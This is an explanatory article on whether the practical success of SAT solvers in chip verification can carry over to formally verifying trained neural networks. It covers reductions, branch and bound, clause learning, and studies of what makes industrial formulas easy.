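# Whether the success of SAT solvers and hardware verification carries over to trained neural networks

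## Satisfiability solving and neural network verification

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Neural network verification is the problem of proving that a network's output has some property for every input in a given region, tested or not. Both problems are NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method for either that is fast on every case. Even so, in practice programs called SAT solvers settle formulas with millions of variables, and chip makers use them to check circuits. Whether verification of trained networks can have similar success depends on what the two problems have in common.

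### Formulas and clauses

SAT solvers take formulas written as an "and" of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of literals and a literal is a variable or its negation. The clause "a or not b or c" is false only when a is false, b is true and c is false. Each clause therefore forbids one combination of values, and satisfying the formula means finding an assignment that avoids all the forbidden combinations. Malik and Zhang (2009), in *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success*, give a small formula that no assignment satisfies, with the clauses "x1 or x2", "x1 or not x2", "not x1 or x2" and "not x1 or not x2". Each clause forbids a different one of the four possible assignments. Any formula can be converted to this form by adding a few extra variables, with only a linear increase in size.

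Circuits translate into formulas almost directly, since logic gates already compute "and", "or" and "not". Suppose an engineer wants to know whether two signals f1 and f2 in a circuit always agree. The formula "(f1 and not f2) or (f2 and not f1)" is true exactly when they differ. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the engineer has a bug and the input values that trigger it. If the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, the signals agree on every input. A proof of correctness therefore requires the solver to rule out every possible assignment.

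The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. SAT is in NP because a computer can check a satisfying assignment in one pass through the clauses. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that every problem in NP translates efficiently into SAT, as Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*. A problem with this property is called NP-hard, and an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, as SAT is, is called NP-complete. A method that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length, would also make tens of thousands of other problems solvable in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives examples that include colouring a map with three colours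 and finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm for SAT runs in polynomial time on all formulas. We cannot infer from this which formulas are slow for a given algorithm to solve, or how often they arise in practice. A single formula cannot be hard in this sense, because the result concerns how running time grows over an infinite family of formulas. Malik and Zhang emphasize the words "worst case" because practical formulas are non-adversarial, meaning that nobody chose them to be difficult for the solver.

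A formula with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 assignments, while a solver can visit perhaps a billion points of the search tree (about 2^30) in a day. It finishes only if it can rule out almost the entire tree without visiting it. Solvers manage this on many practical formulas but fail badly on some others. Nordström (2013), in *Proof Complexity and Practical Hardness of SAT*, contrasts real-world formulas with millions of variables, which solvers handle, with tiny formulas that are "totally beyond reach". The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

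### Properties of networks

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) states the verification problem in a general form. The verifier is given a network that computes a function f, a bounded region X of inputs, and a property P of outputs, and must prove that P(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

The standard case is local robustness. For an image that the network classifies correctly, X is the set of all images that differ from it by at most ε in each pixel. The property is that the correct label's score stays at least as high as every other label's. A proof covers the infinitely many images in X but none outside it. Other properties cover more than the inputs near a single example. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and one of their properties was that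 the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Bunel and colleagues build the property into the network. For local robustness against one rival label, they add a layer that subtracts the rival's score from the correct label's score. This turns verification into the problem of minimizing that margin over the region X. If the minimum is positive, the correct label scores higher than the rival throughout X. Any input in X with a negative margin is a counterexample.

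The network's non-linear steps make this minimum hard to find. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to the result z. The neuron's phase is active if it passes z on and inactive if it outputs zero. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is linear on the inputs that produce those phases, and linear programming, the standard efficient method for optimizing linear functions under linear constraints, finds the minimum over those inputs. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues report that this exponential growth also occurs in practice when a general-purpose solver has to enumerate the cases, and that the approach works only for very small networks.

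Many of the combinations never arise. If z lies between 3 and 5 for every input in X, the neuron is active throughout X, and the solver doesn't have to consider the inactive case. It has to consider both cases only for unstable neurons, whose computed lower bound is negative and upper bound is positive. Shrinking X usually leaves fewer unstable neurons, which is one reason local robustness is easier to verify than most properties.

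*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three answers a verifier can give: proved, refuted by a counterexample, and inconclusive. A complete verifier always reaches one of the first two if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier may return the third, but it is still useful because its proofs are as valid as a complete verifier's and it is usually much faster.

### A network with two neurons

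A network small enough to verify by hand shows where the time goes. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), y = h1 + h2.

The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.

Bound propagation, the attempt that requires the least computation, works layer by layer to compute ranges guaranteed to contain every neuron's value. With plain intervals, x1 + x2 lies between -2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. The same range holds for h2. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 4, which is true but too weak. For y to equal 4, both neurons would have to output 2 at the same time, but h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = -1. The bound is loose because the interval calculation doesn't account for the neurons sharing their inputs.

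Better bounds keep part of that information. Current verifiers enclose each unstable neuron between straight lines, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. If z lies between l and u, the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Here l = -2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1, and

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

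The x2 terms cancel, which intervals could not achieve. The bound falls from 4 to 3 and the property is still unproved.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting an undecided problem into cases and bounding each one. Both neurons are unstable, so the verifier can begin with either. Starting with h1 leads to three cases:

| Case | y equals | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | h2 | y ≤ 2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 + x2 | y ≤ 2 |
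| h1 active, h2 active | 2·x1 | y ≤ 2 |

Two neurons have four combinations of phases, but the first case needs no second split, because h2 is at most 2 in either phase. This proves the property. The bound is also exact, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 2. If the property were y ≤ 1.5, this input would refute it. An incomplete verifier that stops at y ≤ 3 has to return "inconclusive" for both the true property and the false one.

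For larger networks, the verifier follows the same procedure but keeps a list of undecided cases. It picks a case, splits it and bounds the network's output on each part. It drops every part whose bound proves the property, and it stops if it finds an input that violates the property. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this scheme that differ in how they choose, split and bound cases.

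An alternative to splitting on phases is to split the input region. This suits networks with a few inputs but is impractical for images, which have thousands of pixels to split on. Phase splits add constraints that simple bound propagation ignores, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 in the case "h1 active". Ignoring this constraint did not affect the example, because none of the three bounds needed it, but in general it can leave the bounds too loose. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how the verifier β-CROWN uses adjustable multipliers to include such constraints in the bounds.

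In this example, the early bound avoided checking one of the four cases. With a thousand unstable neurons, the full tree has 2^1000 leaves, and a complete verifier finishes only if its bounds rule out nearly all branches near the top. Similarly, a SAT solver with a million variables has to rule out most of its search tree early.

### Why verification is NP-hard

SAT is NP-complete even when every clause has three literals. Any such formula can be translated into a neural network so that checking one property of the network determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Neural network verification is therefore NP-hard.

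With true as 1 and false as 0, the earlier clause "a or not b or c" fails only at a = 0, b = 1, c = 0. The neuron ReLU(b - a - c) outputs 1 for that assignment and 0 for the other seven. Any clause can be encoded this way as ReLU(1 - s), where s is the sum of the clause's literals and "not b" counts as 1 - b. The sum of these neurons' outputs, with one neuron per clause, is the number of clauses that an assignment makes false.

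A network also accepts fractions, which are not truth values. For example, the neuron above outputs 0 at a = b = c = 1/2. The construction must therefore penalize fractions, and it does so with x - ReLU(2x - 1), which rises from 0 to 1/2 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, this penalty is zero only at the two ends.

Let the network's output y be the sum of all the clause neurons and one penalty per variable. Then y = 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no such assignment exists, y is at least 1 wherever all inputs lie between 0 and 1. In that case, rounding each coordinate of an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that breaks some clause. Before rounding, that clause's neuron can fall short of 1 by at most the total distance that rounding moves its three variables, and the penalties of those variables add up to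 exactly this distance. For example, at a = 0.3, b = 0.8, c = 0.1, the clause neuron gives 0.4 and the penalties give 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The property "y ≥ 1/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The network has a single hidden layer, and its size is proportional to the formula's.

Katz and colleagues published a proof along these lines in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found two flaws in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), one of them in the penalty for fractions. This penalty was meant to confine each input to values near 0 or 1, but it is also zero in the middle of the interval, so an input of one half passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with an expression that is zero only at 0 and 1, and which on that interval equals the penalty above with its sign reversed.

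The other flaw was in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate without showing that its coordinates can be written in polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of each neuron's phase. Once the phases are fixed, linear programming can check whether a matching counterexample exists. The theorem still holds after both repairs, and Katz and colleagues corrected their proof in a later version. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none exists is the complement of that problem, just as unsatisfiability is the complement of satisfiability.

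The repaired argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below some fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

Two other restrictions also do not help in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for every input region that contains an open set, even a tiny ball around one image.

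A network can be hard to verify even if it has few inputs. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers, with up to n neurons in each hidden layer, can have on the order of n^((ℓ-1)d) linear pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that enumerating these pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that SAT takes exponential time.

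*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no complete verifier is fast on average over small random changes to the weights for every starting network. The difficulty therefore does not always depend on exact weight values. The simplex method for linear programming is different, because its worst cases disappear under small random changes, which explains why it is fast in practice. The proof adds noise to every weight and constant of a network that encodes a formula. It uses formulas in which either all clauses can hold together or at least a tenth of them fail under every assignment. The gap in the network's output between these two kinds of formula grows with the number of clauses, and noise of a small fixed size almost never closes it.

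That theorem still starts from a network built to be hard, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. The weights of a network that encodes a formula come from the formula's clauses, while a trained network's weights come from data and an optimization procedure that had no formula to encode. The hardness theorems above do not apply to trained networks, just as the Cook–Levin theorem does not determine how long a solver will need on the formula for a particular chip. Some networks are as hard to verify as the hardest formulas, but finding out whether trained networks are among them, or whether bounds let a verifier close most branches early, requires studying those networks and how training produced them.

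## The argument from solver success, and the objections to it

The hardness theorems leave open how difficult trained networks are to verify. Many people who build verifiers are optimistic and cite the history of SAT. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) make this argument most directly in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. They concede that verification has exponential worst cases and that realistic networks can have tens of thousands of neurons. But they argue that SAT also has exponential worst cases, and sophisticated algorithms still solve very large formulas.

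### What the precedent supports

This history shows that NP-hardness alone is no reason to call network verification hopeless. On its own it shows little more, because SAT solvers also fail on some formulas, including tiny ones that no solver can settle. An optimist therefore needs a reason to think that trained networks resemble the formulas that solvers handle well. Duong, Xu and colleagues offer one, writing that the clauses that arise in network verification share important characteristics with industrial formulas, which come from practical tasks such as checking a circuit.

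That resemblance is hard to establish. In their verifier, each neuron has a Boolean variable for its phase, and the formula starts with only clauses such as "neuron 1 is active or neuron 1 is inactive", which rule nothing out. The formula for a chip, by contrast, describes every gate from the start. A network verifier must derive its useful clauses during the search by doing arithmetic on the weights, so any structure in those clauses depends on the verifier's bounds as well as on the network.

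*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) proposes a reason why the first verifiers scaled badly. Reluplex and its contemporary Planet borrowed from SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to formulas containing arithmetic. In an SMT solver, a SAT solver proposes truth values and a second program, the theory solver, checks whether any numbers are consistent with them. Reluplex and Planet moved the choice of phases from the SAT solver to the theory solver. The paper argues that they therefore lost several techniques that let SMT solvers scale, including conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which turns each dead end in the search into a new clause.

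If that is right, the networks in the early papers were small because of a poor choice of algorithm, and their size is weak evidence about the problem itself. The results in the same paper only partly support this. NeuralSAT, the verifier that Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer built around clause learning, came second on competition benchmarks to α-β-CROWN, which did not use clause learning at the time. But NeuralSAT was a prototype and lacked its rivals' shortcuts for easy problems. The NeuralSAT team's entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still relies on clause learning.

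Katz and Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, have co-written two papers that each draw a lesson from SMT solving. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) argues that verification has much to gain if researchers stop treating SMT solvers as black boxes and write theory solvers specially for networks. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the Boolean reasoning to an off-the-shelf SAT solver, so that network verifiers benefit from later advances in SAT solving. It appeals to the SMT community's decades of experience.

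Some recent work adapts individual SAT techniques to neural network verification. SAT solvers periodically pause the search to look for new facts, a practice called inprocessing. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, observe that network verifiers had no equivalent, and they build one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) similarly adapts the reuse of learned clauses to a series of related queries about one network. One can treat the history of SAT as a source of techniques worth trying without believing that verifiers will ever handle networks as large as the formulas SAT solvers handle.

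In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also draw on solver success to argue for making advanced AI safe by proof. They cite the routine use of SAT and SMT solvers on chip designs by 2000, and describe finding a proof as a search through exponentially many candidates, a kind of problem that solvers and game-playing AI already handle well. But they expect that most of the powerful systems eventually proved safe will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They would instead have AI write conventional programs, or extract them from trained networks, and prove those programs correct.

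In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) hope that AI will automate much of the specialist labour of writing proofs. Their framework also allows a verifier that checks each output before anyone acts on it, without examining the network. Neither idea depends on verifiers scaling to large trained networks.

### Circuits have designers

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for dividing proofs into parts also explains what is special about circuits. Suppose a proof is 40 steps long, with two options at each step. A blind search has 2^40 candidates, about a trillion. If someone knows what the proof must have established by the halfway point, the search splits into two searches of 20 steps each, with 2^20 + 2^20 candidates in total, about two million. A programmer can often supply that intermediate result, because good programmers divide a program into components and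 have a reason for believing that each one works.

Hardware engineers make chips easier to verify throughout the design process. They divide a chip into modules with defined interfaces, and they state invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every step of the chip's operation. If a tool cannot check a block, they can rewrite it. SAT solvers' success on hardware is therefore partly due to engineers keeping problems within the solvers' reach, and a finished chip may no longer contain the blocks that the solvers failed to check.

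Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts all the weights together to reduce error on the training data. It doesn't reward dividing the network into modules, and nobody rewrites a layer because a verifier failed on it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, credit SAT and SMT solvers with much of the success of hardware verification. But they note that engineers have theories for composing digital circuits from parts and no such theories for AI-based systems. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes a trained network as, crudely, a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. She asks how anyone could take an AI system apart, verify the pieces and draw a conclusion about the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a system by parts normally requires a specification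 for each part, but they point to methods that try to infer the parts and their interfaces automatically.

Machine generation alone does not explain the difficulty, because software also generates the gate-level description of a modern chip. That description is hard to read too, but the engineers still have the design from which the software generated it. Training might produce modules in a network even without a designer, and Tegmark and Omohundro report that researchers can sometimes decompose language models into such modules. However, a verifier could use them only if someone finds them and proves how they behave, whereas a hardware engineer has the modules from the start.

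### Networks often have nothing to check against

Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a property to prove. For circuits, the property is often agreement with another circuit. After optimizing a design, an engineer can give a SAT solver a miter, a circuit that feeds the old and new versions the same inputs and outputs 1 when their outputs differ. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write down in logic what the chip should do.

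Most of what people want from networks has no such reference. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would specify a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. A formula that correctly defined "human" in terms of pixels would make the network unnecessary. Local robustness avoids this problem because its only reference is the network's own answer on one image. Someone still has to choose which changes the network should ignore, and that choice can depend on the task. In Wing's example, a network that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent in the side of a car, but one that does quality control in a car factory should not.

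Requirements for general-purpose systems are even harder to formalize. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so formalizing this requirement takes a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A simpler measurable substitute may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that one proposal amounted to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

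*Sciduction* (2012), an earlier position paper by Seshia, notes that even specifications for conventional systems are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent. To get around the problem of specifying the network's own task, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. For example, it is easy to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object without mentioning the network.

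However, the proof now needs a model of the car's surroundings. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even define all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, and they expect that a model broad enough to cover every possibility would produce too many false alarms to be useful. They propose proving safety under explicit assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives. If an assumption fails, the car can at least detect that the proof no longer applies.

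Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications too, by proposing them, criticizing them and finding cases where two candidates differ. People would still have to decide which candidate is right.

The missing specification is a very strong objection to inferring from the success of chip verification that someone will soon prove a chatbot harmless. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower inference that verifiers will scale on local robustness or collision-avoidance rules, because people can already write those properties down and the obstacle is the search.

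### Changing the network

Hardware verification succeeded with both solvers and the cooperation of designers, so one could also conclude that the people who build networks should cooperate with verification. Wing asks whether developers could impose the desired property as a constraint during training, so that the finished network has it by construction. Seshia and colleagues likewise call for training methods that use the specification.

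Tegmark and Omohundro go further and replace the network with a program extracted from it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is also a favourable one because addition has a well-known specification.

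On this view, the analogy supports a research programme but is no basis for forecasts about networks that developers train without verification in mind. Much then depends on how much performance systems lose when developers make them verifiable. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss, because they think networks get their advantage from how they learn rather than how they run, so a program extracted after training should perform as well. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software but considers it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

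Duong, Xu and colleagues point out that some earlier methods modify a network to make it easier to verify, so they do not verify the original. This is harmless if the developer deploys the modified network, but the proof does not cover a network that is already in use.

### Claims that cases can test

Hardware has several advantages, so we cannot tell from its record alone which of them the solvers needed. The analogy combines five claims, each of which may or may not hold for networks.

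1. The instances have usable structure. If so, verifiers should finish on trained networks after visiting a tiny part of the search tree, and should do much worse on networks of similar size that someone built to be hard, such as those that encode difficult formulas.
2. Facts learned in one part of the search help elsewhere. A clause that forbids one combination of k phases rules out a fraction 1/2^k of all combinations. With two phases that is a quarter, but with forty it is less than a trillionth. Researchers can test the claim by switching clause learning off in a verifier and counting how many problems it still solves.
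3. Designers cooperate. The relevant comparison is between two networks for the same task, one of them trained with verification in mind, using the same verifier on both and measuring any loss of accuracy.
4. The task splits into parts. Someone would have to state a property of a group of neurons, prove it separately and use it in a proof about the whole network, with less total work than a direct proof takes.
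5. A specification exists. It has to be precise enough for a verifier and close enough to what people want from the network that a proof is worth having.

Duong, Xu and colleagues verify networks without modifying them, so their optimism is justified only if networks that nobody designed for checking contain usable structure and reusable facts. Their critics can accept that circuits have usable structure and split into parts, but reply that engineers designed them that way. Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, help decide between these views. A SAT solver can work on such a network directly, so if the solver still struggles, continuous arithmetic cannot be the reason.

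## Industrial formulas and the search for what makes them easy

To check whether trained networks share what makes industrial formulas easy to solve, we would need to know what that is. SAT researchers have looked for the answer since the 1990s. Most of their proposals describe a pattern in the formula that a solver could exploit, so it helps to know what a solver does.

### How a solver learns from a dead end

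Nearly all solvers for industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and six clauses over the variables a to f are enough to show every step:

1. not c or d
2. not a or not c or e
3. not d or not e
4. b or c
5. not b or c or f
6. not b or c or not f

The solver starts with guesses, called decisions, and each decision opens a new level. Suppose it sets a to true at level 1, b to true at level 2 and c to true at level 3. After each decision, the solver performs unit propagation: it looks for clauses in which all literals but one are false, because the last literal must then be true. The first two decisions force nothing. After the third, clause 1 forces d to be true and clause 2 forces e to be true. Together these values make clause 3 false, so the solver has reached a conflict.

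The solver traces the cause by resolution, a rule that takes two clauses containing the same variable with opposite signs, drops that variable and joins what remains. Clause 2 had forced e, so the solver resolves clauses 3 and 2 on e and gets "not a or not c or not d". Clause 1 had forced d, and resolving on d leaves "not a or not c". The tracing stops here because only one literal of the new clause belongs to the latest level. The new clause follows from the original six clauses, so the solver can add it to the formula without changing the answer.

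This conflict did not depend on the decision on b, so the solver jumps back past level 2 to level 1, where a is still true and the learned clause forces c to be false. Clause 4 then forces b to be true, clause 5 forces f to be true, and clause 6 fails. Resolving clause 6 with clause 5 gives "not b or c", and resolving that with clause 4 gives "c". A clause with one literal must hold regardless of any decision, so the solver undoes all its decisions and sets c to true. Propagation makes d true and a and e false, and all six clauses hold whatever the values of b and f.

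A search that only backtracks would have tried c = false next, failed, and moved on to b = false. Clause 4 would then have forced c to be true again while a was still true, and the search would have repeated the first conflict. The learned clause prevents only one repetition in this formula, but in a large formula the same bad combination can come up in an enormous number of branches.

If the formula also contained the clause "a or not c", the run would be the same until c becomes true, then end in a conflict with no decision left to undo. That proves the formula unsatisfiable, and the resolution steps behind the learned clauses form a written proof. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that a CDCL solver therefore cannot refute a formula much faster than it could write down the shortest resolution proof, however well it chooses its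 decisions.

Practical solvers add several techniques to this loop. Watched literals speed up propagation because the solver tracks only two literals per clause and doesn't have to look at the clause until one of them becomes false. Activity-based branching picks the next decision from variables involved in recent conflicts, so the search stays in one part of the formula for a while. A restart drops all decisions but keeps the learned clauses. Solvers also simplify the formula during the inprocessing pauses described earlier.

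Restarts show how much such details matter. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, compared three restart policies on 2,145 formulas from a tool that searches programs for bugs. The solver took an average of 18 seconds without restarts, 9 with a standard restart schedule, and 6 when it restarted after every conflict. The researchers don't expect that ranking to hold for other kinds of formula.

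### Progress since the 1990s

Published running times from different decades reflect both better algorithms and faster computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, separated the two effects by running old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. They used 200 formulas and allowed 900 seconds for each.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
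|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The three newest solvers solved an average of 94 formulas on the old computer, and the three oldest solved an average of 80 on the new one. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware. Most of the algorithmic gain came between 2003 and 2008, although later solvers had little room to improve on a set of 200 formulas. The formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, so the developers of later solvers could also have tuned their programs on them.

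The same experiment included solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to illustrate different periods. On the 2019 computer, his plain backtracking solver finished 4 formulas and his CDCL solver finished 98. Adding a preprocessor, which simplifies each formula in advance, raised these figures to 45 and 104. CDCL therefore made a very large difference, though preprocessing narrowed it.

SAT solvers still compete every year. The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, call for 300 to 600 formulas in the main track, allow 5,000 seconds for each, and require a certificate that a separate program can check, whether the answer is satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The winner solved 276, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), which developed the parallel solver Mallob. Mallob solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores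 and 200 seconds. The 800-core runs had 32 times as much processor time as the main track and solved 9 per cent more formulas, which suggests that extra hardware helps little with the ones that remain. Organizers choose challenging formulas, so these counts do not show what share of everyday industrial formulas solvers fail to solve.

### Treewidth and backdoors

Most attempts to explain this success begin by representing the formula as a graph, with a node for every variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause.

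Treewidth measures how far the graph is from being a tree. It is defined by removing the variables one at a time and, after each removal, connecting the removed variable's remaining neighbours to one another. The width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is removed, and the treewidth is the smallest width over all orders. A tree has treewidth 1, while a graph of n variables that are all connected to each other has treewidth n - 1. Some SAT algorithms run in time that is exponential only in the treewidth and linear in the length of the formula. Small treewidth would therefore fully explain why industrial formulas are easy, if they had it and if solvers took advantage of it.

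Mateescu (2011), in *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, compared treewidth with solving time for 287 of the 292 industrial formulas from the 2009 SAT competition, using the times of that year's winning solver. Computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard, so Mateescu calculated a lower and an upper bound for each formula. The bounds were often far apart, but several formulas that the winner could not solve in 10,000 seconds had lower treewidth than formulas it did solve, because their upper bounds were below the solved formulas' lower bounds. Among the solved formulas, the bounds differed little between those solved quickly and those solved slowly.

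A backdoor is a small set of variables that, once assigned, can make the rest of the formula easy to solve. It is a strong backdoor if unit propagation alone settles the formula after any assignment to the set. In the six-clause example, the variable c alone is a strong backdoor, because propagation leads from c = true to a satisfying assignment and from c = false to a conflict. With a strong backdoor of k variables, a solver has at most 2^k cases to try, however long the formula is. A weak backdoor is a set for which at least one assignment lets propagation find a solution, so only satisfiable formulas have one.

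Neither definition allows for clause learning. Zulkoski and colleagues defined a version in which the solver may learn clauses and restart, but may make decisions only on variables in the set. They proved that for some formulas the smallest backdoor is exponentially smaller when the solver can both learn and restart than when it can only learn. Finding a small backdoor can take longer than solving the formula, so they worked with upper bounds on the size of the smallest one.

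### Community structure

Many real networks, such as networks of friends, fall into groups with many links inside and few between. Modularity puts a number on this. For a division of the graph into groups,

Q = sum over groups C of [ e(C)/E - (d(C)/D)² ],

where e(C) is the number of edges inside C, E is the number of edges in the graph, d(C) is the number of edge ends at the variables of C, and D = 2E is the number of all edge ends. The first term is the share of edges that lie inside the group, and the second is the share to expect if edges joined variables at random. The modularity of a formula is the largest Q that any division gives.

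The clauses "a or b or c", "d or e or f" and "c or d" give a graph of two triangles joined by one edge, with seven edges in all. If each triangle is a group, each group contains 3/7 of the edges and half of the edge ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 - (1/2)²), or about 0.36. Putting all six variables in one group gives Q = 1 - 1 = 0.

*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) computed modularity for competition formulas, with edges weighted so that every clause counts equally. Modularity was high for most industrial formulas and low for random ones. Zulkoski and colleagues later found averages of 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones. Solvers do well on industrial formulas and badly on random ones, which suggested that community structure might be the cause. But Ansótegui and colleagues also found that learned clauses usually contain variables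 from several communities, so a solver gradually destroys the structure as it works.

The origin of the communities can be traced in one important class of formulas, those produced by bounded model checking. This method tests whether a circuit can reach a bad state within k steps, and its formula contains one copy of the circuit's logic per step, with each copy connected to the next. Baud-Berthier, Giráldez-Cru and Simon, in *On the community structure of Bounded Model Checking SAT problems*, analysed 513 problems from a hardware model checking contest. Average modularity rose from 0.85 with 5 steps to 0.92 with 60, and the communities increasingly followed the order of the steps, although a typical community covered several successive steps. Some of the structure in industrial formulas therefore comes from repeating the circuit's logic at each step, and would be there even if the circuit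 itself did not divide into clear parts.

### How well the measures predict solving time

Earlier studies had tested these measures on different formulas, so the measures were hard to compare. Zulkoski and colleagues computed as many of them as they could for about 7,000 formulas, including around 1,200 industrial formulas of mixed origin and around 5,000 from the bug-finding tool. For each measure, they fitted a model of the logarithm of solving time and reported R², the share of the variation that the model accounts for. Every model except the combinations of five included the number of variables, and those in the table's first six rows also included the number of clauses.

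| Measure | R², mixed industrial formulas | R², formulas from one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Treewidth | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Communities | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Variables with the same value in every solution | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Best combination of five measures | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Many computations did not finish, so the rows cover different subsets of the formulas, and small differences between rows mean little. The columns differ much more. When all the formulas came from one tool, size alone predicted most of the variation in solving time. For industrial formulas in general, even the best combination of measures left about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained.

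Industrial formulas had higher modularity and relatively smaller treewidth than random ones, but these measures did not predict which industrial formulas would be slow to solve.

In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical SAT Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) got much better predictions from a finer measure. They divided each formula into communities, then divided each community in the same way until no further division raised modularity. They reasoned that people build systems as parts within parts, and that formulas describing such systems should have the same structure. They computed 49 quantities from the resulting trees, such as the size of the smallest communities and the number of edges between them. On 10,869 formulas, a classifier using these quantities distinguished verification, random, cryptographic and other formulas with about 99 per cent accuracy, and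 a model of solving time reached an R² of 0.83.

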